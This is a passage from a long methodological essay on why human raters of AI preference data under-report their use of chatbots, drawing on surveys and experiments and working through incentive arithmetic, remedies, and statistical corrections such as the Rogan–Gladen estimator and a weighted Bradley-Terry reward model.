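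The clearest evidence of false denial is the 20 summary writers who left telltale signs of AI use but answered no. Pasting in a chatbot's summary clearly counts as AI use, the question named ChatGPT, and the page promised that workers would not be penalized for answering yes. Inattention may account for some of the 20, because one of the two signs was impossible speed, and a worker who rushes the task may also rush the question about it. Disagreement over what counts as AI use is a more plausible explanation for inaccurate answers among workers who did more of the writing themselves. *Prevalence and Prevention* suggests that people who lightly edit AI text may be less likely to report it.

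### Self-reports compared with logs

Usage logs seem to offer a more direct test, since they don't depend on guessing from a text who used AI. Several studies have compared self-reported use of AI or other digital media with logged use, but they cover habits over weeks or months. In one, described by the psychology news site PsyPost in *Most people rarely use AI*, members of the public estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing data. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), compares anonymised ChatGPT logs with survey answers for whole groups, so it can't test whether any one person answered correctly.

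Research on other media suggests that such errors go in both directions. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites earlier work in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated how often they visited it. People who have to recall a month of small actions will make mistakes even if they have nothing to hide. Asking raters about AI use straight after each label avoids most of that difficulty.

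Logs can also be wrong about who used a tool. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot, and the teachers reported more use than the logs recorded. Their reports may have been accurate, because 40% of those surveyed had lent their phones to other teachers to use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone would truthfully report use that the log assigned to someone else. Raters who share an account or work side by side would cause the same problem.

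Changes in behaviour can also reveal AI use that surveys miss. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of data from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31.3% relative to graph problems. In a college placement test, a similar but smaller fall appeared only when students were unsupervised. Large surveys had found little or no change in the dishonesty that high-school students admitted to. Sensitivity can't be calculated from response times, because they don't show which student used AI on which problem, but they do give reason to doubt the survey results.

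How much under-reporting a study finds also depends on what researchers accept as proof of use. *Artificial Integrity*, a preregistered study of 81 undergraduates, found "concerning" AI use among 41% to 70% of them, depending on which signals were counted. If 30% of such a class truthfully admitted to it, the sensitivity of their declarations would be 73% by the strictest measure and 43% by the loosest.

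### Clicks, model versions and modes

None of these studies measured how accurately people declare AI help when the task is a single click. The detectors for summaries, reviews and manuscripts need text, and a preference label has none. A rater who knows that AI use can't be detected from a click may feel safer denying it. But a rater who only looked up a fact has less to hide than a worker who pasted in a whole summary. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, so it would be wrong to apply the 35% or 57% from the summary experiment to preference labels.

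They also provide no test of the model version. ChatGPT was the most common "AI model" in the JAMA Network declarations, at 62.9%, but that is only a product name. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026) describes more specific records, kept by a first-year software engineering class at the University of Sydney. The students' journals recorded each prompt, the AI's output, the model and version, and what the student intended. Each week, students had to submit a journal or declare that they had used no AI. The journals are very close to a tool-use record, and 105 students submitted 962 prompts over ten weeks, so people can evidently fill in such a form. Only the provider's logs or a screenshot could show whether the versions they wrote down were correct.

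The stated mode of use may be the least certain field. Of the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use, 87% said it had improved the quality of their writing, which is about the most acceptable answer they could give. That may well be true, but neither He and Bu's method nor the AACR detector can distinguish text polished by AI from text written by AI, so neither could have detected a false answer.

Errors in the mode would matter even if a project knew its overall sensitivity. In the invented check, raters declared 140 of 200 assisted labels. Suppose 120 of the 200 were lookups like Tomas's and 80 were verdicts like Ines's, and raters declared 108 of the lookups and 32 of the verdicts. The overall sensitivity is still 70%, but it is 90% for lookups and 40% for verdicts. Verdicts, the mode that matters most, would make up 40% of the actual use but 23% of the declared use, so the dataset would look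 safer than it is.

A project can measure these figures if it has recorded sessions or a built-in assistant with a log. It asks raters for declarations and compares each answer with the recording or log, separately for each mode of use. As with the recorded sessions in the datasheet entry, the result is best read as an upper limit on how accurate declarations are when use is unobserved. The number of raters matters as much as the number of labels. If 200 independent labels give a sensitivity of 70%, the true figure is probably between 63% and 76%. If the same 200 labels come from ten people, and three of them never declare anything, the 70% is weak evidence of how often the next ten raters the project hires will declare their use.

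## Why raters under-report, and what recording does to their work

Raters who never declare an assisted label may be forgetful or careless, but some may have decided that silence pays better. Filling in a declaration takes time, and it may cost a rater future work if the people who assign that work prefer raters who don't use AI. Silence costs nothing unless someone finds out. A rater who cares only about money would declare an assisted label when:

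time cost + expected loss from declaring < chance of being caught × penalty

The expected loss from declaring is the chance that the declaration will cost the rater something, multiplied by the amount.

### The price of a declaration

Every figure in this example is invented. A rater who earns $15 an hour spends ten seconds on the form declaring AI use, which costs about 4 cents. The rater also believes there is a 2% risk that declaring will lose them $20 of future work, which adds 40 cents, for a total of 44. A rater caught hiding AI use loses $50. If the project catches 1% of undeclared assisted labels, hiding AI use costs 50 cents on average, so the rater does better to declare. At a 0.5% catch rate the average cost falls to 25 cents, and the rater does better to say nothing.

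| Situation | Cost of declaring | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of detection | 44 cents | 50 cents | Declare |
| 0.5% chance of detection | 44 cents | 25 cents | Stay silent |
| 0.5% chance, and the form takes three seconds | 41 cents | 25 cents | Stay silent |
| 0.5% chance, and no risk to future work | 4 cents | 25 cents | Declare |
| No chance of detection and no risk to future work | 4 cents | 0 cents | Stay silent |

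A shorter form makes little difference, because most of the cost comes from the risk to future work. Removing that risk changes the answer, as long as the project sometimes catches people. But a preference label is a single click, which leaves almost no trace of AI use, so the last row is probably the closest to ordinary labelling. In that row, a rater who completely trusts the project still saves 4 cents by staying silent. Few people would lie for 4 cents, so the outcome depends on things the inequality leaves out, such as honesty, embarrassment and whether the rater thinks the question applies to them.

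Raters also act on how likely they think detection is, which may be far from the actual likelihood. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers and their clients through interviews and surveys. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the work itself. The clients were much less sure they could, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5.

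According to the inequality, people who expect others to notice their AI use should declare it readily. Yet only 5 of the 41 freelancers interviewed volunteered the information as a rule, while 16, the largest group, disclosed AI use only if the client asked. Most held back because they thought AI use was so ordinary that raising it would be awkward, not because they were afraid. One took a client's failure to mention it as permission. The remedy for these people is to ask them, and a form after each label does that.

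The freelancers believed that a client who objected to AI use could end the contract or demand a refund. Most said they would accept this or file a dispute with little hope of winning. None reported a direct conflict over AI, so these are only expectations. Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, still had no formal platform-wide guideline on AI use when Hwang and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025. Freelancers who write reports or code do different work from raters, but annotators also find jobs on Upwork and depend on clients' ratings in the same way.

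### When a declaration is a confession

A ban on assistants raises the cost of declaring their use. Suppose the $50 penalty applies to any use of AI, and the project enforces it whenever it learns of a breach. Declaring then costs $50.04 for certain, while silence still costs 50 cents on average if the chance of detection is 1%. To make declaring cheaper than silence, the project would have to raise the penalty for hidden use above $5,000, far more than it could collect from someone who earns $15 an hour.

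Hwang and colleagues found this reasoning among freelancers. They collected AI policies from clients and asked 100 freelancers how they would interpret them. Clients who banned AI expected workers who used it anyway to disclose this in some form, but the freelancers often saw a ban as a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would only confirm misconduct. They were more willing to disclose under policies that allowed AI. These are stated intentions, but they fit the finding that fewer crowd workers summarizing medical abstracts admitted to using AI when it was banned.

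Some of the policies were also unclear about what they banned. A few clients with a "no AI" rule still allowed AI for drafting or administrative work. Freelancers tended to think that strict policies allowed more than they did and that permissive ones allowed less. Tomas, working under a vague ban, could reasonably decide that he was allowed to check a fact about lisinopril and had nothing to report.

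A ban may still be the right choice for a project that wants unaided judgments and can supervise its raters, because it gives them a reason not to use a chatbot. However, it is a poor way to get raters to declare their use of AI tools.

Raters can also have reasons to declare AI use that didn't happen. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas expects people whose employers encourage AI use to exaggerate how much they use it. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes office staff who sent chatbots pointless questions because their employers counted tokens, the units of text a model processes. Amazon has since scrapped an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by token use.

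Something similar could happen in preference labelling. If a project required raters to fact-check with an assistant, as Liu and colleagues required theirs to use search engines, a rater who skipped the check would have a reason to say they had done it. A project that pays a bonus for each declaration of AI use creates the same problem. If the bonus is 10 cents and the form takes 4 cents' worth of time, a false declaration earns the rater a net 6 cents.

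### Whether raters tell the truth when nothing threatens them

An obvious response is to promise raters that declaring AI use will have no consequences. The case for this assumes that raters will tell the truth once they face no penalty, that label buyers can make a promise raters will believe, and that recording AI use doesn't change how raters judge.

An anonymous survey is a fair test of whether people tell the truth when nobody can punish them for their answers. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while about 90% said their peers did. The most common answer for the student's own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

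The three researchers attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that others would view favourably. People can show this bias even when they face no threat. Imas adds that they may want to look good to themselves as well as to the researcher.

They then asked 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey why the gap existed. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, respondents compared admitting AI use to admitting that you are lazy or can't do the coursework on your own. One thought that students feared being caught and expelled. These answers suggest motives for hiding AI use, but the respondents were explaining other students' behaviour and might have misjudged it.

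Students' estimate of their peers' use may also be too high. They hear talk of ChatGPT and see it open on other people's laptops, so they can come to think everyone uses it when only a minority does. The Hechinger Report points to similar research on alcohol and drugs, which finds that students often overestimate how much their peers consume. Imas acknowledges that he doesn't know the true figure. He guesses 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT on students' screens when he walks through his classroom, but the same kind of evidence may mislead the students.

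The gap between the two figures may also come from the wording of the second question, which The Hechinger Report describes as being about "the average student". If 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, and everyone who knows this can truthfully answer yes. So 90% could say yes even if no student lied about their own use. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, both figures should estimate the same thing because every respondent is also somebody's peer, but that doesn't follow if the question was about the average student. The wording is a weaker explanation for the difference in frequency, though students could still produce that difference by overestimating how often their peers use AI.

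If nobody falsely claimed use, the sensitivity of the students' answers would be 67% at a true rate of 90%, and 100% at a true rate of 60%. The survey doesn't establish where the true rate lies between 60% and 90%.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates, which didn't rely on guesses about peers. The experiment found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions did, so if its estimate is right, direct questions missed about two-thirds of the cheating. Cheating is more shameful than using a permitted tool at work, so this fraction can't be applied to raters. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the Chicago gap that people conceal AI use when asked directly.

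The crowd workers who left telltale signs of AI use are closer to raters, and most of them denied using it despite a promise that they would lose nothing by admitting it. Some may have been embarrassed, and others may not have believed the promise. Embarrassment could be a particular problem in preference labelling, where raters are asked for their own judgment. Hwang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people hide AI use more often in tasks closely tied to personal assessment. A physician hired for her medical knowledge may find it harder than a crowd worker to admit that a chatbot decided her answer.

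So removing the penalty probably brings in some true declarations, and it is unlikely to bring in all of them.

### Whether buyers can keep the promise

When a buyer promises not to penalise AI use, the promise covers decisions made later, with the declarations already on file. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants decided what workers should earn and consistently gave less to those who had used AI. The result held across different tasks, types of worker, forms of payment and perceptions of the quality of the work, including when real money went to gig workers.

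An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), reported the same pattern in 11 studies with 3,846 participants. A pay cut for declared use would be certain, unlike the 2% risk in the example. If a project paid 50 cents per label and deducted 30% for declared AI use (figures that are also invented), each declaration would cost the rater 15 cents.

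Admitting to AI use can hurt a person's reputation as well as their pay. The psychologist Jessica Reif became interested in this after employees told her that they hesitated to use AI because of how colleagues might react, not because of its output. In four experiments covered by PsyPost, with more than 4,400 people, she and her colleagues found that observers saw people who used AI as less competent and less motivated.

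Kim and colleagues attribute the pay penalty to perceived effort and perceived agency. Perceived agency is how far the worker is seen as the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. For a preference label, that contribution is the choice between the answers, which Tomas made himself and Ines did not. In the studies, workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay, so recording the mode of use should protect raters like Tomas. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web that managers tend to assume AI took over the work when workers disclose its use without details. Recording only "used AI" would therefore expose Tomas to much the same suspicion as Ines. The mode field helps him, but it also gives Ines a reason to claim that she only looked up a fact.

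A buyer may have a better reason than prejudice to penalise a rater who declares that she copied a chatbot's verdict. If the project wants human preferences, her label is worth very little, because the buyer could have asked the same chatbot directly for a fraction of the price. The buyer wants truthful declarations before the labels arrive, but afterwards has a reason to use them to decide which raters to stop hiring. Raters can work this out, so even a sincere promise not to penalise them may fail to persuade them.

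A contract can make the promise harder to break. In the 2026 paper, employment contracts that prohibited cuts in compensation reduced the penalty.

A labelling contract could guarantee the same payment for every label, whatever the rater declares. Future work is much harder to protect, because a buyer can stop inviting a rater without giving a reason, and the rater would struggle to prove that a declaration was the cause. In the invented example, the whole 40-cent risk comes from losing future work, so guaranteeing payment only for finished labels would not reduce it.

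### What visible records do to the judging

The best evidence on whether recording changes people's judgments comes from a field experiment with annotators. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US workers on Upwork, all with experience in data annotation or a related field, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers made an initial choice for each image and then saw an AI system's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

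The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an invitation to repeat it for $20. An HR specialist scored everyone to guide those invitations. In the private condition, workers knew the specialist would see only how often their final answers were right. Workers in the public condition knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. A third group received the public version with a reassurance that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform. Almog told all three groups that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same kind of help.

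| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The second column combines both public groups because they behaved almost identically. Workers under observation took about two seconds longer over their initial choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting bad recommendations. When Almog reversed a random 14% of the private group's switches in a simulation, the average benefit from AI fell to almost exactly the level in the public groups. This means the observed workers rejected good advice about as often as if they had ignored some of the advice at random.

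Reassuring workers made no measurable difference. The rate of switching was 4.0 percentage points lower than in the private group without reassurance and 4.6 points lower with it. In a questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet those expectations by using less AI.

The workers' main fear seems to have been that AI use would make them look unsure of themselves. After the task, Almog let each worker choose which strength the client's public feedback would emphasise. Among workers who expected that feedback to reveal their level of AI use, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the others. Preference raters are also paid for their judgment, so they may well have the same fear.

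They also had good reason to expect a penalty. Almog had 93 returning workers score profiles of their colleagues. Part of their pay depended on how well a colleague they were likely to be matched with did on the next job. They still marked down AI use, although they had recently been in the same position themselves. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a profile's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

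The experiment doesn't test recording on its own, because the software tracked switches in every condition and no group's use of AI went unrecorded. It shows what happens when workers know that someone with influence over their next job will see the record. If no such person sees it, recording might have no effect on the judging, or a smaller one that this design couldn't detect.

The result also needs care because the images had correct answers and the AI was more accurate than any worker alone, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. A rater who follows a chatbot less often may give a more useful label on a matter of taste, such as whether Ruth likes the longer medical answer, but could give a less accurate one on a matter of fact. If Tomas worries about how a declared lookup will appear to the project's manager, he may skip it and choose the friendly answer that says ibuprofen is fine.

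Almog's workers could not conceal a switch, but raters with a chatbot in another window can keep using it and press "none". Declared use can therefore fall after a project starts showing declarations to managers, even if actual use stays the same. An Adidas executive's account, reported by The Next Web, is closer to Almog's result. The executive said that when the company made its engineers attribute work to AI, they stopped using it because they didn't want their best work to carry a chatbot's name. This is one manager's impression, but the engineers could choose whether to use the tool at all.

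### Remedies and the evidence for them

The evidence best supports keeping declarations from the people who set pay and assign work, because this is close to the difference between Almog's private and public conditions. A project could give the declarations to a separate team and let managers see only raters' accuracy on test items. After everyone has been paid, it could pass the tool-use records to analysts under new rater codes. The form should explain exactly who will see what, as Almog's instructions did. Telling raters that the project trusts them is no substitute, judging by the experiment, in which reassurance had little effect.

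With this separation, the analysts can exclude Ines's labels if she copies most of her verdicts, but they can't tell her manager to retrain or replace her without breaking the promise. The project will go on paying for verdicts it could have bought from a chatbot. Managers can still act on poor accuracy, but that won't catch a rater who copies from a good assistant. Small projects may not have two teams to separate, and could ask an outside organisation to hold the records. Almog's experiment measured AI use, not the truthfulness of declarations, so it can't be used to estimate how much the sensitivity would improve.

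Separation inside the project also fails if the published dataset reveals the same information. Almog planned to include workers' AI use in public feedback on their Upwork profiles, but the university's human subjects committee objected that this could harm them. He then asked the workers concerned whether they wanted it included. About 30% asked for its removal, and he left it out for everyone. A project that publishes rater codes beside tool-use records should assume that some of its raters would object too.

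An amnesty is a promise not to punish raters for past AI use if they declare it by a certain date, so they need not fear that a declaration will be treated as a confession. It suits a project that began with a ban and later decided it needed accurate records. The nearest test is the promise made to the summary writers. Many of them still denied using AI, even though they were asked straight after the task and had no earlier false statement to correct. An amnesty would also come late for label-by-label records, because raters forget which items they had help with. Raters who expect another amnesty may also wait for it before declaring anything.

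Paying raters for the time it takes to declare AI use is cheap. Ten seconds for each of 100,000 labels comes to about 278 hours, or $4,200 at $15 an hour. In the invented example, this payment would remove only 4 of the 44 cents, so it can't make up for a threat to future work. It matters more once raters feel safe, because the extra time may then be their only remaining reason not to declare. Even a little extra work can change answers, as it did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. The payment should be the same for "none" as for any other answer, and the form should take about as long either way. Otherwise raters have an incentive to declare use that didn't happen or deny use that did.

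Kim and colleagues found some experimental support for contract terms, but a term protects raters only to the extent that they can enforce it, and the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study had little faith in disputes. A stronger contract would guarantee a fixed amount of work as well as the rate of pay, so that raters who declared AI use in the first week couldn't lose the second week's work because of it. Buyers may resist, because the guarantee would also cover raters who turn out to be careless.

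Raters also under-report because they disagree over what counts, and clearer rules address this. Hwang and colleagues recommend giving examples of permitted and prohibited uses, and they found that freelancers who had already worked under explicit AI policies were better at interpreting new ones. They also argue that a single checkbox produces both over- and under-reporting. They propose a "disclosure ladder" instead, in which minor uses need no disclosure, larger ones need a note, and fully automated work needs approval or an audit. In a preference dataset, exempting minor uses would lose information that an analyst may need. Most people would consider checking a fact a minor use, but if Tomas's chatbot was wrong about lisinopril, his lookup decided the label. A form can keep the steps and still require raters to report minor uses, as long as it makes reporting them very quick.

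Honesty pledges would probably cost less than the other remedies, but the evidence above is a poor guide to whether they work. Hundreds of ICML reviewers broke their agreement not to use AI, but that was not a pledge to report use truthfully, and the conference had no comparable group without the agreement. A project with a built-in assistant could test pledges better by showing one to a random half of its raters and comparing everyone's declarations with the assistant's log. If raters normally declared 70% of their assisted labels, the project would need about 290 assisted labels in each half for a good chance of detecting a rise to 80%. It would need more if several labels came from the same rater.

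## Analysing preference data with imperfect declarations

When raters don't declare every use of an AI tool, a project still has to decide what to do with the declarations it has. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, and raters consulted the invented chatbot Larkspur for 3,000 of them. They declare this use for 40% of the 3,000 (a sensitivity of 0.40) and correctly answer "none" for 98% of the other 7,000 (a specificity of 0.98).

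| | Used Larkspur | Used no assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use | 1,200 | 140 | 1,340 |
| Declared none | 1,800 | 6,860 | 8,660 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The 40% is close to the admission rate among summary writers who showed telltale signs of using AI, which was 35%. It is also realistic to assume that false denials are more common than false admissions. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gathered studies that compare people's survey answers with evidence of what they had done. When the behaviour was shameful, far more people falsely denied it than falsely admitted it. For example, 85% of the Ugandan firms that had evaded tax did not admit it when asked directly.

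An analyst who takes the column at face value will conclude that 13.4% of the labels are assisted, less than half the true share.

### Estimating the true share

If the analyst knows the error rates, a little algebra recovers the true share. Call the true share p, the declared share q, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. Raters declare a fraction Se of the assisted labels and wrongly declare a fraction 1 − Sp of the unassisted ones, so

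q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example it gives 0.114 / 0.38, or 30%.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain when the estimator fails. If Se + Sp equals 1, raters declare use equally often whether or not they had help, and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give impossible answers. With the error rates in the example, the declared share must lie between 2% and 40%. If raters declared use on only 1% of labels, the formula would give about −3%, a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit these raters or that chance has distorted a small sample.

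The correction is also only as precise as the estimated error rates. If these rates came from a check of 200 assisted and 200 unassisted labels, the 95% interval around the 30% would run from about 23% to 37%, and collecting ten times as many unchecked labels would hardly narrow it. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating specificity from only 32 people without HIV.

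### Estimating the difference between assisted and unassisted labels

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether assisted labels lean towards Larkspur's preferences. She has Larkspur choose an answer for every comparison and counts how many labels match its choice. In truth, 80% of assisted labels match and 65% of unassisted ones do, a gap of 15 points. But she can only group labels by what raters declared, and each group contains both assisted and unassisted labels.

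The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of declared labels that really are assisted. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "none" labels that really are unassisted. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas, here with the letters used above:

PPV = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)) = 1,200 / 1,340 = 0.896

NPV = Sp × (1 − p) / (Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p) = 6,860 / 8,660 = 0.792

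Call the match rates of assisted and unassisted labels a and u. If the misdeclared labels resemble the correctly declared ones, then

match rate of declared labels = PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × u = 78.4%

match rate of "none" labels = (1 − NPV) × a + NPV × u = 68.1%

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

visible gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (a − u)

The bracketed term is the attenuation factor, the fraction of the true gap that appears in the data. Here it is 0.688, so the analyst sees a gap of 10.3 points instead of 15. Dividing 10.3 by 0.688 recovers the true gap.

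The factor depends on how common assistance is as well as how truthful raters are. If only 5% of labels were assisted and raters were equally truthful, the factor would be 0.48 and the visible gap would be 7 points. An analyst comparing the two datasets could wrongly conclude that assistance had less influence in one of them.

A larger dataset doesn't remove the bias from imperfect declarations; it only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied the pay of remote jobs using a language model's guesses about which jobs were remote. Farahat drew 200 new samples from the data, each as large as the original, and the uncorrected 95% interval missed the true value every time.

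### Filtering and weighting

The simplest use of the column is to delete the 1,340 declared labels. About 21% of the remaining 8,660 are assisted. Deletion lowers the share of labels that match Larkspur's choice from 69.5% to 68.1%, whereas a perfect filter would lower it to 65%. Deletion also discards 140 unassisted labels and changes the mix of questions. If raters mostly seek help with medical questions, the reward model will learn from fewer medical comparisons.

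Filtering by how raters used AI can be more selective. An analyst who wants to measure human taste might delete labels where the rater declared getting a verdict from AI, but keep those where the rater declared using it to look something up, since checking a fact can improve a label.

Weighting keeps every label but multiplies its training loss by a number between 0 and 1. An obvious weight is the probability that the label is unassisted, which is 0.10 for declared labels and 0.79 for the rest. Assisted labels still carry 22% of the total weight. Weights based only on the declaration column cannot bring that share below 21%, because the column does not distinguish the 1,800 undeclared assisted labels from undeclared unassisted ones.

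Weights are more useful when several raters share an assistant. If four of the five raters on an item declare that they took Larkspur's verdict, the analyst can give each of the four a quarter of a vote, so that Larkspur's verdict counts once. To do this, the analyst needs declarations that record the assistant's name as well as the mode.

### A reward model with an assistance term

Another option is to keep the declared labels and have the reward model estimate the influence of assistance separately. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). Adding a constant for assisted labels wouldn't help much. It is arbitrary which answer is called A, so the constant would only measure whether assisted raters favour the answer in that position. The term has to point towards a particular answer, such as the one the assistant prefers:

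P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γ × d × h))

Here d is 1 if the rater declared using Larkspur and 0 otherwise, and h is +1 if Larkspur prefers A and −1 if it prefers B. Training estimates γ together with the scores.

The assistance term, γ × d × h, measures how much more likely a declared label is to match Larkspur's choice than an undeclared label on an equally close comparison. If γ is 0.77 and two answers have equal scores, an unassisted rater picks Larkspur's choice half the time, and an assisted rater picks it 68% of the time. This difference doesn't prove that raters copied Larkspur, because they may have looked up a fact and learned that its choice was right.

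After training, the builder drops the term and uses only the scores, which estimate what raters would have preferred without help. The quality of this estimate depends on the column. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every comparison in the example has the same score difference in favour of Larkspur's choice.

| Model | Estimated score difference | γ |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance term | 0.82 | None |
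| Term based on declarations | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Term based on actual use | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Using the declarations removes just under a third of the error in the score difference. The rest remains because the model treats the 1,800 undeclared assisted labels as unassisted, so the scores still include Larkspur's influence on those labels.

An analyst who knows the error rates can do better by treating each label as a mixture:

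P(choice) = w × P(choice if assisted) + (1 − w) × P(choice if unassisted)

The weight w is the probability that the label is assisted. The formula above gives 0.90 for declared labels (d = 1) and 0.21 for the others (d = 0). In the example, using these weights recovers 0.62 and 0.77.

To fill in h, the analyst has to run the model version each rater used, so h may have the wrong sign for some items if the record names only a product. If the analyst replaces h with the difference in length between the answers, γ measures whether assisted labels favour longer answers, and they don't need to know the version.

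### When raters hide one mode more than another

These corrections assume that raters are equally likely to declare every assisted label, but they may hide copied verdicts more often than lookups. Suppose the 3,000 assisted labels are 1,800 lookups, which match Larkspur's choice 70% of the time, and 1,200 copied verdicts, which match 95% of the time because a chatbot doesn't always give the same answer. The average match rate is still 80%. Each row below has 1,340 declarations and a true gap of 15 points.

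| Lookups declared | Verdicts declared | Visible gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 10.3 points | 15.0 points |
| 60% | 10% | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 20% | 70% | 18.1 points | 26.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 30% in every row because it depends only on the totals, but the gap is badly wrong in the last two rows. If raters hide verdicts, filtering also raises the share of copied verdicts in the dataset from 12% to 12.5%, because it removes 1,080 lookups and only 120 verdicts.

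In the last row, raters consider lookups too minor to mention, and the correction makes the answer worse. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* found the same problem in real surveys by comparing responses with administrative records. Corrections that wrongly assumed errors were unrelated to respondents' characteristics increased the bias in every case examined. Those errors were in the outcome, while a declaration is an explanatory variable, but the faulty assumption is similar.

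Farahat's job data show how large the problem can be for an explanatory variable. The language model rarely labelled an office job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it identified. The estimated pay gap between remote and office jobs was about 9% instead of 15%. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

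*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists exceptions to the rule that random errors shrink an effect, and two of them apply to the mode field. One is a variable with several categories. If 300 of 1,000 declared lookups were really copied verdicts, "lookups" would match Larkspur's choice 77.5% of the time instead of 70%, and would seem more influential than they are. The other is a questionnaire in which the same person reports both the cause and the outcome. A rater supplies both the label and the declaration, so a moment of carelessness can cause errors in both.

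### Harder questions attract more help

Even perfect declarations wouldn't show how assistance affected the labels, because raters choose when to seek help. Suppose they mostly do so on factual questions, where unaided raters already match Larkspur's choice 75% of the time, compared with 60% on matters of taste. If a third of the unassisted labels and 80% of the assisted ones are factual, the assisted labels would have matched 72% of the time without any help. Assistance then accounts for only 8 of the 15 points between the match rates of assisted and unassisted labels.

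The bias can also go the other way. Raters may seek help on hard comparisons, where unaided people match Larkspur's choice less often. Agreement on those comparisons would then have been below 65% without help, and assistance would have raised it by more than 15 points. Comparing assisted and unassisted labels on the same item helps, but raters who ask for help may know less about the subject than those who don't.

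Labelling software can remove this problem by offering a built-in assistant on a random half of the comparisons. The two halves are then equally hard on average. The analyst has to compare all the labels in each half, including those for which raters ignored the tool. Excluding those labels would let raters' choices about when to use the tool affect the comparison again.

Suppose labels match Larkspur's choice 72% of the time when the tool is on offer and 66% when it isn't, and raters open it for 40% of the comparisons that offer it. If the offer makes no difference to the other labels, the effect on those 40% is 6 / 0.40, or 15 points. If raters without the tool use Larkspur on their phones for 10% of comparisons, the two halves differ in use by only 30 percentage points, and the effect is 6 / 0.30, or 20 points. Facts that raters remember from earlier items can also obscure the difference.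 Randomising by rater reduces this problem but requires more raters.

The result applies to the labels for which the offer changed raters' use of the tool, and help might affect the other labels differently. Farahat found such a difference in the pay gain from remote work, which was about 13% for the jobs that were remote, while the estimated gain for the other jobs was about 23%. An ordinary regression mixes the two figures and gives more weight to the one for the smaller group. A builder cleaning an existing dataset needs the effect on the assisted labels, while one planning to give everyone an assistant also needs the effect on the rest.

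A random offer can help with false declarations too. Mahajan (2006), in *Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification*, proved that an analyst can recover a relationship despite errors in a yes-or-no variable by using another variable correlated with its true value. The offer could be that variable, as long as it doesn't change how truthfully raters declare.

### Checking a sample of labels

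The most direct way to estimate the errors is to compare declarations with logs from a random sample of sessions. The project has to plan this in advance. Farahat could reread old job adverts to see which jobs were remote, but Tomas's recorded choice of A for item 412 doesn't show whether he opened a chatbot.

The check has to include both labels declared as assisted and labels declared "none". In the example, a check of 200 labels declared as assisted would find about 179 correctly declared, but it would miss the 1,800 assisted labels that raters did not declare. A check of 200 "none" labels would find about 42 assisted. Scaling each result up to the size of its group and combining the two gives the true share of 30%.

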